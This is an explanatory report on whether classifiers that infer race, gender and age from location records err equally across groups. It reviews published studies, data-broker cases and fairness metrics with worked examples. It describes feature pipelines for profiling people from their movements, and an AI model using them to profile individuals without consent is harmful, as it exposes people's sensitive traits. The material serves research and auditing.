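# Demographic inference from location data: are its error rates equal across race, gender and age?

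## What is demographic inference from location data?

Demographic inference from location data means guessing a person's race, gender, age or a similar trait from time-stamped records, from any source, of where that person or their device was. A model called a demographic classifier makes the guess, usually with a score for how likely it is to be right. These models rely on patterns in how people travel. In *On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals*, Uğurel, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that younger people in the Seattle region make a larger share of their trips to schools, a fairly strong pattern (a correlation of about 0.5 in size). They also found that men cycle more and travel alone more than women, but no correlation with gender reached 0.08, so a classifier that guesses gender from such weak patterns will make mistakes.

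### Kinds of location data

Sources of location data differ in what triggers a record and how precisely they locate a person. *Ethical and Privacy Considerations with Location Based Data Research* (Tonetto, Mohan and colleagues, 2024), a review of 118 papers on human mobility, describes the main sources. A phone company's call records log a position whenever the user makes or receives a call, but locate the phone only to within 100 metres to 10 kilometres. A transit card records the stop where its holder boards and, in some cities, the stop where the holder gets off. GPS readings from a phone are accurate to between 10 and 100 metres. The location on a geotagged post or photo is equally precise, but exists only if the user posts something.

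Many phone apps also send out positions ("pings") in the background. Some reach the market through advertising auctions. When an app offers an advertising slot, the request to bidders can include the phone's advertising identifier, the time and a precise location. A bidder can keep all of this data, as the broker Mobilewalla did, according to the Federal Register's *Mobilewalla Inc Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2024). The oldest source is the travel diary, in which survey respondents record their trips, including purpose and mode of transport, and answer questions about themselves.

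The main distinction in this report is between check-ins and passive traces. A check-in is a record that a user creates on purpose by announcing or tagging a visit to a named place. Researchers call a named place with a category, such as a restaurant or a clinic, a point of interest (POI). A passive trace consists of location records that a phone, app or network collects without the user acting each time. Call records and transit card records also count as passive traces, because people phone a friend or catch a bus for other reasons and the location is a by-product. Geotagged photos are closer to check-ins, although the motive differs. *State of the Geotags* (2017) points out that people open Foursquare, a check-in app, mainly to share where they are, whereas people who geotag a photo are usually more interested in the picture.

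People choose which visits to share as check-ins, and they leave out most of them. In *On the Validity of Geosocial Mobility Traces*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2013) compared check-ins with phone location records from the same 244 Foursquare users. Their app logged each phone's position every minute, for two weeks on average, and collected the user's check-ins over the same period. They counted any stay of six minutes or more as a visit, and matched a check-in to a visit if the two were within 500 metres and 30 minutes of each other. Of 30,835 visits, 89% had no check-in. Most of the missing visits were to routine places, most often workplaces, shops and places to eat. For about 60% of users, five places accounted for more than half of the missing visits.

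The reverse error was almost as large, with 75% of the 14,297 check-ins matching no visit. Over half of these unmatched check-ins put the user more than 500 metres from the phone's actual location. Users with many of Foursquare's reward badges produced more of these remote check-ins. The exact percentages are specific to one app in 2013, whose game-like prizes invited cheating, and to people who had agreed to install a tracker. However, *Will Check-in for Badges*, a separate survey of Foursquare users, also found significant misrepresentation, so the problem was not limited to the 244 users in this study. A classifier that uses check-ins has only the places people chose to report, while a good passive trace also includes home, the office and the petrol station.

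### Who wants the guesses

Location data usually arrive with no demographic information attached, as *I Don't Have a Photograph, But You Can Have My Footprints*, a study of Instagram users, observes. Passively collected traces give transport planners cheap, plentiful and constantly updated data, but they do not show who was carrying the phone. An agency therefore cannot tell from the traces alone who would bear the cost of a new toll road, or whether an extended transit line reaches underserved communities. Uğurel and colleagues add that smartphone data sets under-represent some groups, so a plan based only on them may overlook those groups. In *HiCoTraj*, Xie, Jiao and colleagues (2025) also name targeted public-health work as a use for demographic inference. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded their work.

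Data brokers sell advertisers the audiences they want to reach. *Explaining data broker* (Rijo, 2026) defines a broker as a business that collects personal information about people with whom it has no direct relationship and sells or licenses it to others. California's platform for deletion requests lists 575 of them. The consumer files behind The Markup's *Who's buying your personal data* (2026) show that Acxiom, one of the biggest brokers, had made predictions in more than 3,000 categories, and that its customers included large insurers, banks and drug companies. One Oregon woman who obtained her 58-page file said that much of it was incorrect. Her file is evidence of demand for such predictions, but it is weak evidence of how well location-based guesses work, because Acxiom draws on far more than location.

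The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, sued the data broker Kochava in 2022. The FTC's *Second Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) alleges that Kochava sold phone positions alongside "audience segments", lists of devices that a customer could narrow by age, gender, ethnicity or the kinds of place the owner had visited. Kochava advertised that its location feed covered 125 million monthly users. The complaint does not explain how Kochava determined each person's ethnicity, and some of its profile data came from other brokers, so we can't assume that it inferred ethnicity from location alone. A settlement proposed in May 2026 would bar Kochava from selling data associated with sensitive locations without people's consent, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC to Ban Kochava From Selling Sensitive Location Data* (2026). Kochava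 neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the law firm Willkie (2026).

Researchers also use demographic guesses to check other systems for bias. A fairness audit measures how a system's performance differs between demographic groups, so auditing a program that predicts a traveller's next stop, for example, requires knowing which group each traveller belongs to. If nobody asked the travellers, auditors can use a classifier's guesses instead, but any differences in the classifier's accuracy between groups then carry over into the audit.

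### Training, testing and the source of the labels

To build a classifier, researchers start with people whose traits they already know. They reduce each person's trace to a set of numbers, such as the share of visits to each type of POI, the distance covered or the usual hour of the first trip. Then they fit a model that predicts the known trait, called the label, from those numbers, and test it on people left out of the training. Uğurel and colleagues trained on 70% of their data, used 10% to tune the model and tested on the remaining 20%. For a harder test, they trained on surveys from 2017 and 2019 and tested on one from 2023, after the pandemic had changed how people travel.

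In *Computational Socioeconomics*, Gao, Zhang and Zhou (2019) describe the method's appeal, which is that a model can learn from a small sample labelled by questionnaire and then cheaply label nearly everyone else in the data. Some newer systems don't need to be trained on labelled data. Xie and colleagues, for example, give a general-purpose language model a written account of a person's week and ask it for that person's age bracket, income and education. They still need labels to measure how often the model is right.

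A label is only ever somebody's record of a trait, and the "errors" in a test are disagreements with that record. For race and gender the most direct record is what people report about themselves in a survey. The travel diaries from Seattle come with such answers. So do the data in *Learning Demographic-Conditioned Mobility Trajectories with Aggregate Supervision* (2026), which come from a smartphone panel whose members filled in six rounds of questionnaires between 2020 and 2022. (That paper calls the panel's phone records passive check-ins. Since the phone logs them by itself, they are passive traces in the sense used here.)

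Social-media profiles are a cheaper source, and a well-known study of check-ins on the Chinese network Weibo relied on them. Profiles provide labels only for users who fill in the relevant field, and nobody verifies what they enter. Where profiles lack the trait, researchers can pay annotators to judge it. For the Instagram study, crowd workers used people's photos to label the ethnicity of 1,015 users and the gender of 241. These labels reflect how a stranger perceives someone, which may not match how that person identifies.

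In residence-based inference, an analyst works out where a person appears to live and estimates their race from the racial makeup of that census area, without asking or looking at them. The home is fairly easy to find. Kochava's own rule, quoted by the FTC, was to take a device's resting position between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. and exclude known business locations. Because the census figure describes a neighbourhood, this method will mislabel many people who belong to a local minority.

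Commercial suppliers sometimes deliver demographic labels with the traces, and it can be hard to know how accurate the labels are. Wang, Carroll and colleagues (2026), in *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?*, used app data on 5,000 residents of Shenzhen that included age, gender, occupation and income, which they describe as "operator-derived". They checked that each trace and record belonged to the same person by comparing the community the person visited most with the home on file. These matched for 71.4% of people, against 0.2% after a random reshuffle. This is good evidence that the traces and records were linked correctly, but it cannot confirm that the gender on file is correct. If the operator had guessed any of the traits, the test would partly measure whether two guesses agree.

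Xie and colleagues avoid the problem by testing on a synthetic dataset, NUMOSIM, although they refer to real-world data in their abstract. The dataset's labels are exact because its people are invented, but this solution is unsatisfying because the results may not carry over to real people.

### Reading a classifier's errors

A confusion matrix is the standard way to show test results. It is a table that compares the true groups with the guessed ones. Here is an invented example in which a classifier guessed whether each of 100 people was aged 60 or over.

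| | Guessed 60 or over | Guessed under 60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truly 60 or over** | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| **Truly under 60** | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| **Total** | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all guesses that are right, here 84% (8 plus 76 out of 100). A group's base rate is its share of the whole population, here 20% for the older people.

Recall is the share of a group's true members whom the classifier assigns to that group, calculated along a row. The classifier correctly identifies 8 of the 20 older people, a recall of 40%, and 76 of the 80 younger ones, a recall of 95%. Precision is the share of people assigned to a group who truly belong there, calculated down a column. Of the 12 people the classifier guesses are 60 or over, 8 are, a precision of 67%. An advertiser who buys a list of "over-60s" will care mostly about precision, but recall matters more for an older person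 whom a transport plan might overlook.

When a group's base rate is low, a program can have fairly high accuracy but poor recall for that group. A program that labeled everyone as under 60 would be right for 80% of these 100 people but identify none of those aged 60 or over. Real groups can be much smaller than a fifth of the sample. In the 2023 Seattle survey, people aged 75 and over made up about 5% of those with a recorded age, so a classifier that never guessed "75 or over" would lose only about five percentage points of accuracy.

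Many classifiers give each person a score, and the confusion matrix depends on the cut-off someone chooses. Two other measures use the scores themselves.

AUC is the chance that a random member of a group scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Wang and colleagues used less than a week of movement data and reached an AUC of 0.708 for above-median income but only 0.559 for gender.

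Calibration is the agreement between a classifier's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. Of the guesses a classifier makes at 60% confidence, 60% should be right. A model can rank people well, and so have a high AUC, while its stated probabilities are too high or too low.

All of these figures can be averages over everyone in the test, which can hide poor results for a particular group. Xie and colleagues' results show signs of this. One of their models placed 44% of people in the right one of four age brackets, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.32. For income, which had six brackets, accuracy was 29% and F1 was 0.13. They attribute the gap between accuracy and F1 to less reliable guesses for brackets with fewer people.

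Uğurel and colleagues make the general complaint that you may know from an error rate that a model is wrong 20% of the time, but not which 20% of cases it gets wrong. In the table above, 12 of the 16 mistakes fall on the older fifth of the population. Another classifier might get 16 of the 20 older people right and 68 of the 80 younger ones. Its recall would be close to even, at 80% for older people and 85% for younger people. Its accuracy would still be 84%, so someone who sees only that figure cannot tell which classifier produced it or whom it gets wrong.

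## How do the classifiers work, and how accurate are they overall?

Published AUCs for inferring gender from location data range from about 0.55, barely better than chance, to above 0.9. The studies used different records, people and ways of turning location traces into numbers, so neither end of the range represents the accuracy of such classifiers in general.

### From raw records to features

A check-in names the venue, but a passive trace contains only coordinates and times, so researchers have to infer where the person stopped and what was there. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022) did this for GPS traces from Beijing in *On Inferring User Socioeconomic Status with Mobility Records*. They deleted any point that would have required implausibly fast travel, and recorded a stay wherever someone remained within a set distance for longer than a set time. They then labelled each stay with the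 most common point-of-interest category in the map squares around it. With this method, a visit to a doctor on a street full of restaurants will probably be recorded as a restaurant visit. *Where you go is who you are* (2023) found that programs that infer venue type from coordinates depend heavily on good venue maps.

Researchers call the numbers they compute from these stays features. Spatial features measure how far someone ranges. A widely used one is the radius of gyration, the typical distance between a person's recorded positions and the centre of those positions:

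$$R_g = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-p_c)^2}$$

Here the $p_i$ are the $n$ recorded positions and $p_c$ is their centre. A person with half their records at home and half at an office 10 km away has a radius of 5 km. Temporal features include the share of travel at weekends and how similar one day is to the next. Activity features describe the kinds of places a person visits. Uğurel and colleagues note from earlier work that frequent stops at beauty salons can hint at gender, and that short, regular stops at a school suggest that the person is a parent.

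Features like these summarise how a person moves but not where, so two people who live at opposite ends of a city can have identical values. The alternative is to use a separate feature for each district or venue and train the model to learn which places are associated with which group.

### The "location to profile" method

In 2015, Zhong, Yuan and colleagues, in *You Are Where You Go*, kept the places and added as much information about them as they could find. They started with 3.35 million users of the Chinese network Weibo whose profiles gave Beijing or Shanghai as their home, and with those users' 81.8 million check-ins in the two cities. To get reliable labels, they kept only verified accounts, whose holders had sent Weibo's owner documents such as a copy of an identity card. They also removed accounts with celebrity-sized followings, which left 159,530 people. Of those who listed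 a gender, 54% were women. Because the accounts were verified, the gender labels are more reliable than most from social-media profiles, but the people are less typical.

Each check-in has a position, a time and a venue, which the method treats separately. For position, Zhong and colleagues divided each city along its main roads rather than into a square grid, because people travel along roads. For time, they used 48 bins, one for each hour of a weekday and one for each hour of a weekend day.

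Describing the venues took the most work, because Weibo's categories, such as "restaurant", are broad. To add detail, the researchers collected 29 million reviews of 2.7 million places from Dianping, a Chinese review site. They matched 35% of Weibo's venues to Dianping's by phone number, name, address and position, and 99.5% of a hand-checked sample of 200 matches were correct. From the reviews, they listed the 200 most important words for each of nine kinds of venue, such as "delicious" for restaurants and "king-size" for hotels, and counted how often those words appeared in Weibo posts about each venue. For venues with no match on Dianping, they trained models to predict the missing review scores from the words in the posts.

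All of this goes into a tensor, a table with three dimensions instead of two. The first dimension is the user. The second is the kind of place, which combines a category with one of 100 clusters of similar review scores and one of 100 clusters of similar keywords. The third is the context, which combines a region with a time bin. A check-in at a cheap, lively restaurant in a particular region at 7 p.m. on a Saturday counts towards one cell. Nearly every cell is empty, because the users originally collected averaged only about 24 check-ins each.

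A technique called Tucker decomposition compresses this enormous, mostly empty table. It approximates the tensor $T$ by a small core tensor $S$ multiplied by three matrices:

$$T \approx S \times_U U \times_L L \times_C C$$

The matrix $U$ describes the users, $L$ the kinds of place and $C$ the contexts, while $S$ holds the strength of the links between patterns in the three. Each user has a row of 200 numbers in $U$. One of these numbers might be high for people who go to expensive restaurants in business districts on weekday evenings. Nobody picks the patterns by hand. Two people with similar habits get similar rows even if they have never been to the same venue, so the method can work with so few check-ins per person.

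A standard classifier then learns to predict gender from the 200 numbers, which were computed without using gender. Zhong and colleagues tried three classifiers, and the best was LambdaMART, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. They trained on 60% of the users, tuned on 20% and tested on the remaining 20%, then averaged the results of ten rounds. They also ran the method with parts of the information left out, and compared it with a simpler method that uses only the list of venues each person visited.

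| Information used to guess gender | AUC, Beijing | AUC, Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Region of the city | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Region and time | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Region, time and venue category | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Region, time, category, reviews and keywords | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| List of venues only (simpler method) | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Zhong and colleagues' full method scores 0.85 in Beijing, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The simplest version, which uses only the parts of the city where someone checks in, achieves about two thirds of that improvement. This is a little surprising, because men and women mostly live in the same neighbourhoods. Presumably they differ in where they go, or at least in where they post from. The gain from reviews and keywords, which Zhong and colleagues stress, is real but smaller.

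In Beijing, the full method predicted gender with 82% precision and 81% recall. Although their paper is unusually thorough, Zhong and colleagues do not say whether these figures are for women, for men or an average of the two, so it does not show whether the classifier misses one gender more often.

The method predicts age as a number of years. Its root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to big misses, was 3.1 years in Beijing and 3.2 in Shanghai. These figures are hard to judge without the spread of ages in the sample, which the paper does not report. If nearly everyone were between 20 and 30, guessing 25 every time would give a root-mean-square error of about three years. Only a third of the users gave an age.

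### Blood type as a check

Zhong and colleagues also tried to predict blood type and zodiac sign, "purely driven by curiosity". These predictions are a useful check on the method. Where people go should reveal almost nothing about either trait, so high accuracy would have meant that something was wrong with the experiment.

The classifier predicted blood type and zodiac sign badly, as it should. Its average recall was 31% over the four blood types, compared with 25% for blind guessing, and 12.8% over the twelve zodiac signs, compared with 8.3%. The gender result of 0.85 is therefore unlikely to come from a gross flaw that would let the classifier appear to predict anything.

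The zodiac figure is still odd. Around 58% of users listed a sign, so the test groups should include many thousands of people, and a gap of more than four percentage points is unlikely to be luck. Zhong and colleagues take it as evidence that their model beats random guessing. One possible explanation is that some users leave a default birthday in their profile and also check in differently from others. If so, a small part of the accuracy for other traits could also come from how people fill in their profiles. This is a guess, and even if it's right, the effect looks too small to cast doubt on the gender result.

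### Travel diaries from Seattle

A November 2025 paper by Uğurel and colleagues reports much worse results for gender inference. They used travel diaries from the Puget Sound region around Seattle, where the regional planning council surveys a random sample of addresses. Their data cover three survey years and 16,620 people, with about 11 trips per person. The diaries record each trip's purpose, mode of travel and the traveller's companions, none of which a phone trace includes.

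They draw each person's travel as a graph. The points are purposes such as home, work or gym, and an arrow joins two points when the person travels from one to the other. Several features come from the graph. One is the entropy of a person's trips, which measures how evenly the trips spread over the different pairs of origin and destination:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{x_i}{T}\log_2\frac{x_i}{T}$$

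Here $x_i$ is the number of trips of type $i$ (say, home to work), $N$ is the number of types and $T$ is the total number of trips. The entropy is 1 for someone who only commutes, with as many trips out as back, and 3 for someone who makes eight trips, each of a different type.

Another set of features counts daily motifs, the basic shapes of a day's travel. Going to work and straight home is an out-and-back, while going from home to the gym to a shop and home again is a cycle. Uğurel and colleagues use six motifs. Finally, co-travel features give the share of trips a person makes alone, with household members or with other people. These were the features most closely tied to demographics. Age, income, gender and household size together explained 22% of the variation in how often people travelled with companions, but less than 1% in how often they made out-and-back trips.

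The appendix gives results for four types of model and five sets of features. The table below shows the best result for each trait, which slightly overstates the method's performance because nobody would know in advance which combination would do best. The "mixed years" columns come from a random split of all three surveys. The "2023" columns come from models trained only on the 2017 and 2019 surveys.

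| Trait | Accuracy, mixed years | AUC, mixed years | Accuracy, 2023 | AUC, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (six brackets) | 53% | 0.85 | 49% | 0.83 |
| Gender | 55% | 0.63 | 52% | 0.57 |
| Household income (five brackets) | 56% | 0.69 | 59% | 0.62 |
| Number of children at home | 81% | 0.86 | 76% | 0.83 |

Accuracy alone can be misleading, as the income results show. The models predicted income more accurately in 2023 than in mixed years, although their AUC fell. In 2023, 58.8% of people with a recorded income were in the top bracket ($100,000 or more), so always guessing that bracket would have matched the best model's accuracy of 58.8%. For gender, the best model reached 52% accuracy in 2023, while always guessing "female" would have been right 48% to 51% of the time, depending on whether you count people with no recorded gender.

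For age, the AUC is high, but the models put only about half of people in the right bracket. The AUC here is an unweighted average of how well the models separate each bracket from all the others. Two of the six brackets cover children under 18, whose school trips make them easy to identify, so the average probably overstates how well the models classify adults.

Part of the fall in 2023 must come from changes in how people travelled after the pandemic. Part may also come from how the data were split. A random split can put one member of a household in the training data and another in the test data. They share an income and many of their trips, so a model could do well partly by matching people to others in their household. Testing on a later year makes this much less likely.

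Calibration also got worse for gender. Uğurel and colleagues sort the guesses into 15 bins by stated confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and the share of correct guesses in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. For the best gender model with all features, this average gap was 1.3 percentage points in mixed years and 4.4 in 2023. Neither gap is alarming, but a small gap doesn't mean the guesses are useful. A model with little information can be almost perfectly calibrated if it gives everyone a 51% chance of being female. For the main model, a neural network, the gap for age rose from 1.8 points to 5.0, while calibration for number of children held up well.

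Adding features did not reliably help. In 14 of 32 comparisons, one of the smaller feature sets gave the best result. In 2023, training one network on all four traits at once did not help much with gender either, though it improved several results when the researchers cut the training data to a small fraction.

The scores may also overstate accuracy on phone data, because they come from diaries. A planner with only GPS traces would first have to infer the purpose and mode of each trip. Uğurel and colleagues cite programs that do this with F1 scores of up to 76% for purpose and 92% for mode, so some of the features used to predict demographics would contain errors.

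### A week of phone data from Shenzhen

The Shenzhen study by Wang and colleagues, published in September 2026, uses passive traces. They mainly tested whether age, gender, occupation and income help a language model predict where someone will go next, and found no detectable gain. To check whether these traits were connected with movement at all, they tried to guess the traits from the traces.

The app data cover seven days in March 2024. Of 4.2 million devices, 2.3 million had enough records on at least six of the seven days. Wang and colleagues then kept only people with a full set of personal attributes and removed food couriers and taxi drivers, whose routes depend on a dispatcher's orders. They drew their 5,000 people at random from the 666,390 who remained. They merged nearby positions into stays and matched each stay to the nearest point of interest within 50 metres, which succeeded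 for 91% of stays. Each person averaged about 66 stays in the week.

They computed just 18 features from these stays. The features describe how far people range, how active and regular they are, how often they return to the same places and how varied those places are. A classifier built from decision trees then predicted each trait separately, using only records from before 2 p.m. on the final day.

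| Trait | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Income above the median | 0.708 | 0.695–0.721 |
| Male | 0.559 | 0.544–0.573 |
| Aged 40 or over | 0.555 | 0.539–0.570 |
| White-collar job | 0.545 | 0.531–0.559 |

Shuffling the labels at random lowered the AUC to 0.50, the same as guessing, for every trait, so the classifiers' weak results reflect some real signal. For every trait except income, though, the classifiers are only slightly better than guessing.

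Income stands out. Richer and poorer people may move around the city differently, or the income on file may itself be based on location, for example on housing prices near the person's home. The Beijing study of GPS traces used house prices near each person's inferred home as its label for socioeconomic status. Wang and colleagues do not explain how the supplier determined income, so the 0.708 deserves more caution than the other three figures.

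They also point out that 18 summary features can't show the maximum anyone could learn from the traces. The study is good evidence that crude features from one week reveal little about gender or age, but it doesn't show how much a data broker could infer from a year of records.

### Why 0.85 and 0.55 can both be right

The gap for gender between Beijing and Shenzhen is huge, and two boring explanations don't account for it. AUC does not depend on how large each group is, so a different mix of men and women would not matter. Bad labels in Shenzhen would lower the score, but they would have to be extraordinarily bad. If a share $e$ of the gender labels were wrong at random in an evenly split sample, a classifier with a true AUC of $A$ would appear to have an AUC of

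$$0.5 + (1-2e)(A-0.5)$$

About 42% of the labels would have to be wrong for 0.85 to look like 0.56, or perhaps somewhat fewer, since this estimate ignores the harm that wrong labels do during training. More interesting possible explanations for the gap are the length of the record, the detail about venues, the difference between check-ins and passive traces, and the people in the sample.

In tests, classifiers guessed people's traits more accurately from longer records. *Privacy-Preserving Sensor-Based Continuous Authentication and User Profiling*, a review, describes an experiment by Solomon and colleagues on two sets of GPS traces. When they used everything recorded about a person, they guessed traits such as gender, age and marital status with about 83% accuracy in one set and 76% in the other. With single days, accuracy fell to 70% and 63%. Phone call records show a similar but smaller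 effect. In two countries covered by the survey of Gao and colleagues, gender guesses improved slightly when researchers kept only people with more active days per week.

A week is short for learning someone's routine. *A statistical framework for measuring the temporal stability of human mobility patterns* (2019) estimated that identifying the areas where people spend most of their time takes about 10 weeks of GPS tracking for those aged 55 and over, 15 for those aged 35 to 54 and 20 for younger people. But a shorter span doesn't always mean fewer records. The Shenzhen residents had more stays in one week (66) than the Weibo users had check-ins in total (24 on average, before filtering). A few dozen check-ins over months may still be more informative about a person than a week of going to the same office. No study here has varied the time span while holding the number of records fixed, so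 we don't know how much of the 0.85 comes from a longer span.

The other explanation that has been tested directly is venue detail. In Beijing, adding each venue's category raised the AUC by 0.03, and adding reviews and keywords raised it by another 0.05. Venue detail can't explain the whole gap, since Zhong and colleagues still got 0.77 without it. However, their model always included which parts of the city a person visited, while the 18 Shenzhen features contain no places. The Shenzhen classifier could therefore use how varied someone's destinations were, but not what or where they were. Variety alone may be a weak clue to gender. *Discovering demographic data of users from the evolution of their spatio-temporal entropy* (2018), which relied on how varied the movements of 153 phone users were, found gender harder to predict than age group.

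Broad categories may not be enough either. The Seattle diaries record whether a trip was for shopping or work, and gender predictions were still poor. Doi, Mizuno and Fujiwara (2020), in *Estimation of socioeconomic attributes from location information*, asked 3,000 people in Tokyo how often they visited dozens of kinds of facility, and predicted gender from the answers much better, with an AUC of 0.92. The strongest predictor was whether someone went to a barbershop or a beauty salon, a difference that disappears if both count as "shopping and services".

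*DeepCity* (Pang and Zhang, 2016) reports an even higher but less trustworthy figure, an AUC of 0.95 for gender. It used Instagram check-ins from New York, Los Angeles and London, a kind of data that researchers have also used to guess race. When Pang and Zhang replaced exact venues with 381 fairly detailed venue categories, the AUC fell to between 0.71 and 0.73. That drop may not be entirely due to the loss of venue detail. Their method gives extra weight to venues whose visitors are mostly of one gender, and as they describe it, they computed these weights from everyone's gender before splitting people into training and test groups. At a venue with only one visitor, the weight depends directly on that visitor's gender, so the right answers could leak into the test. The leak would be worst with exact venues, because each has fewer visitors than a whole category. A similar model without the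 weights scored 0.65 to 0.68.

Studies have only roughly tested the difference between check-ins and passive traces. Check-ins leave out most of a person's day, but the missing part is largely routine, and people may prefer to announce visits that reveal something about them. That would make each check-in more informative than an average stop. Doi and colleagues come closest to testing this. They applied their model, trained on survey answers, to GPS logs from about 150 people, and it did worse. But the logs came from 2011 and covered less than four weeks, and GPS often can't tell which shop in a building someone entered, so the drop could have several causes. A clean test would need to run the same classifier on check-ins and passive traces from the same people, which none of these studies did.

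The best clue to how the sample affects accuracy comes from Pang and Zhang, who reran the Weibo method on their Instagram data without reviews or keywords and got a gender AUC of 0.65 to 0.67. The matching version on Weibo data had scored 0.80 in Beijing and 0.82 in Shanghai. Pang and Zhang suggest that sparse data and the missing reviews lowered the score, but the matching version had no reviews either. The rerun also used different people, cities and labels, with the labels coming from face-recognition software run on profile photos. And because Pang and Zhang were testing a rival to their own method, they had little reason to tune it carefully. The rerun therefore shows that the 0.85 figure does not hold up well on other data, but the cause is unclear.

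The task may have been harder with the Shenzhen sample than it would be in the whole city, because the sample left out couriers and taxi drivers. Most of them are probably men, and they would have been among the easiest men to identify. Wang and colleagues had a good reason to exclude them, but they report no result with them included.

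## What are equal error rates when the trait guessed is race, gender or age?

The studies from Beijing, Seattle and Shenzhen mostly report overall accuracy, so they don't show whether a classifier makes more mistakes about some groups than others. Checking that requires a definition of equal error rates, and the standard ones don't apply directly here because researchers devised them for programs that predict something other than a person's group.

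### The usual tests

Take a bank that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a test called equalized odds, which compares people with the same true outcome. Among applicants who would repay, the bank must approve the same share of each group, and the same goes for applicants who would default. If $A$ is the group, $Y$ the true outcome and $\hat{Y}$ the prediction, the condition is

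$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=0,\,Y=y)=\Pr(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=1,\,Y=y)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

An older test, demographic parity, requires the bank to approve the same share of each group, regardless of who would repay. Hardt and colleagues object that this would rule out even a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates.

Suppose the program guesses whether someone is a woman, and we want to know if it treats women and men equally. The group and the outcome are the same thing, so $A=Y$. Equalized odds compares women and men who have the same outcome. Here no woman and man share an outcome, so every classifier passes. Demographic parity requires the program to label equal shares of women and men as "woman", so a classifier passes only if its guesses contain no information about gender.

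Two sensible questions remain. One is whether recall is equal, for example whether the classifier correctly identifies as large a share of older people as of younger people. The other is whether it guesses one trait equally well within groups defined by another, such as gender among Black people and among white people. A test of the second question is a cross-trait audit. Equalized odds applies to it as written because the group (race) and the outcome (gender) are separate again.

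A gender classifier that correctly identifies 80% of women and 60% of men in every racial group satisfies equalized odds across race, but its recall is higher for women than for men.

### One set of scores, two cut-offs

*FACET* (2023), a benchmark for image-recognition systems, uses recall partly because it does not depend on how common a class is. That is true once the cut-off is fixed, but the most accurate cut-off depends heavily on how common the group is, so recall may not be a safe measure for small groups.

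Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Of 1,000 people, 120 belong to group B and 880 to group A. A classifier gives everyone a score, and members of B tend to score higher. The scores within each group follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0 for A and $d$ for B. The difference between a random B score and a random A score then has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so

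$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below $x$. An AUC of 0.70 requires $d=0.74$. This is roughly the AUC that Wang and colleagues got for income in Shenzhen, and much better than their result for gender or age.

Suppose we want as many correct guesses as possible. We should label someone B only if people with that score are more likely to be in B than in A. Because A is so much larger, that takes a very high score. The two are equally likely at

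$$s=\frac{d}{2}+\frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{880}{120}\approx 0.37+2.69=3.06$$

Almost everyone in A and 99% of B score below 3.06, so the classifier correctly identifies only about one of B's 120 members. Its accuracy is 88%, no better in practice than labelling everyone A.

If we want equal recall instead, the cut-off must, by symmetry, lie halfway between the two averages, at 0.37. This puts 64% of each group on the correct side.

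| | Most accurate cut-off (3.06) | Equal-recall cut-off (0.37) |
|---|---|---|
| **Recall for B** | 1% (1 of 120) | 64% (77 of 120) |
| **Recall for A** | 99.9% (879 of 880) | 64% (567 of 880) |
| **Accuracy** | 88% | 64% |
| **People labelled B** | 2 | 390 |
| **Of those, truly in B** | 1 | 77 (20%) |

Equal recall costs 24 points of accuracy, and four out of five people labelled B now belong to A.

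The gap between 1% and 99.9% in this example comes entirely from the base rate, because B's members are not inherently harder to recognise. The two curves have the same shape, and if each group had 500 members, the most accurate cut-off would also give equal recall, with recall, precision and accuracy all at 64%. So a real classifier's low recall for a minority doesn't by itself show that its features describe the minority badly, although they may, for instance if the minority's check-ins are sparse. An auditor could separate the two explanations by repeating the test with equal numbers from each group and a cut-off chosen for that mix.

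A better classifier would ease the conflict, but it would have to be much better. If both groups have recall $r$ and B has base rate $b$, then

$$\text{precision for B}=\frac{b\,r}{b\,r+(1-b)(1-r)}$$

If 12% of people are in group B, recall must reach 88% for both groups before half of the people labelled B are in B. This requires an AUC of about 0.95, which matches the doubtful *DeepCity* result, the highest for predicting gender from check-ins.

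*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) found unequal precision in a common method that guesses race from a person's name and home area, without movement data. The test used 100,000 North Carolina voters and assigned a race whenever its probability passed 50%. About half of the voters labelled Black were Black, while about 82% of those labelled white were white.

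### Calibration does not remove the conflict

It is tempting to think that the trouble comes from crude scores and that honest probabilities would fix it. In the example, Bayes' rule turns each score into a probability of belonging to B:

$$\Pr(B\mid s)=\frac{120\,\varphi(s-d)}{120\,\varphi(s-d)+880\,\varphi(s)}$$

Here $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve. These probabilities are calibrated by construction, so 30% of the people given a 30% probability of being in B are in B. But the conversion keeps everyone in the same order, so each cut-off still divides people the same way. The most accurate cut-off is a probability of 50%, and the equal-recall cut-off is 12%, which is B's base rate. To equalise recall, we would have to label people B even when their estimated probability of being in A is nearly 88%.

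Calibrated probabilities are still useful to someone who only needs a headcount. In the example, they average about 17% for members of B and 11% for members of A, and they add up to 120, the right total. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, found something similar in a sample of almost 20,000 North Carolina voters, of whom 25% were Black. Adding up the probabilities from one name-based tool gave a Black share within 0.3 percentage points of the true share.

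When Pipal and colleagues used the tools' probabilities as weights to estimate how much more often Black voters than white voters registered as Democrats, they understated the gap by 58% to 81%. The weighting makes the groups look more alike because a person with a 40% probability of being Black counts partly towards both. A planner with accurate totals may therefore still misjudge the differences between groups.

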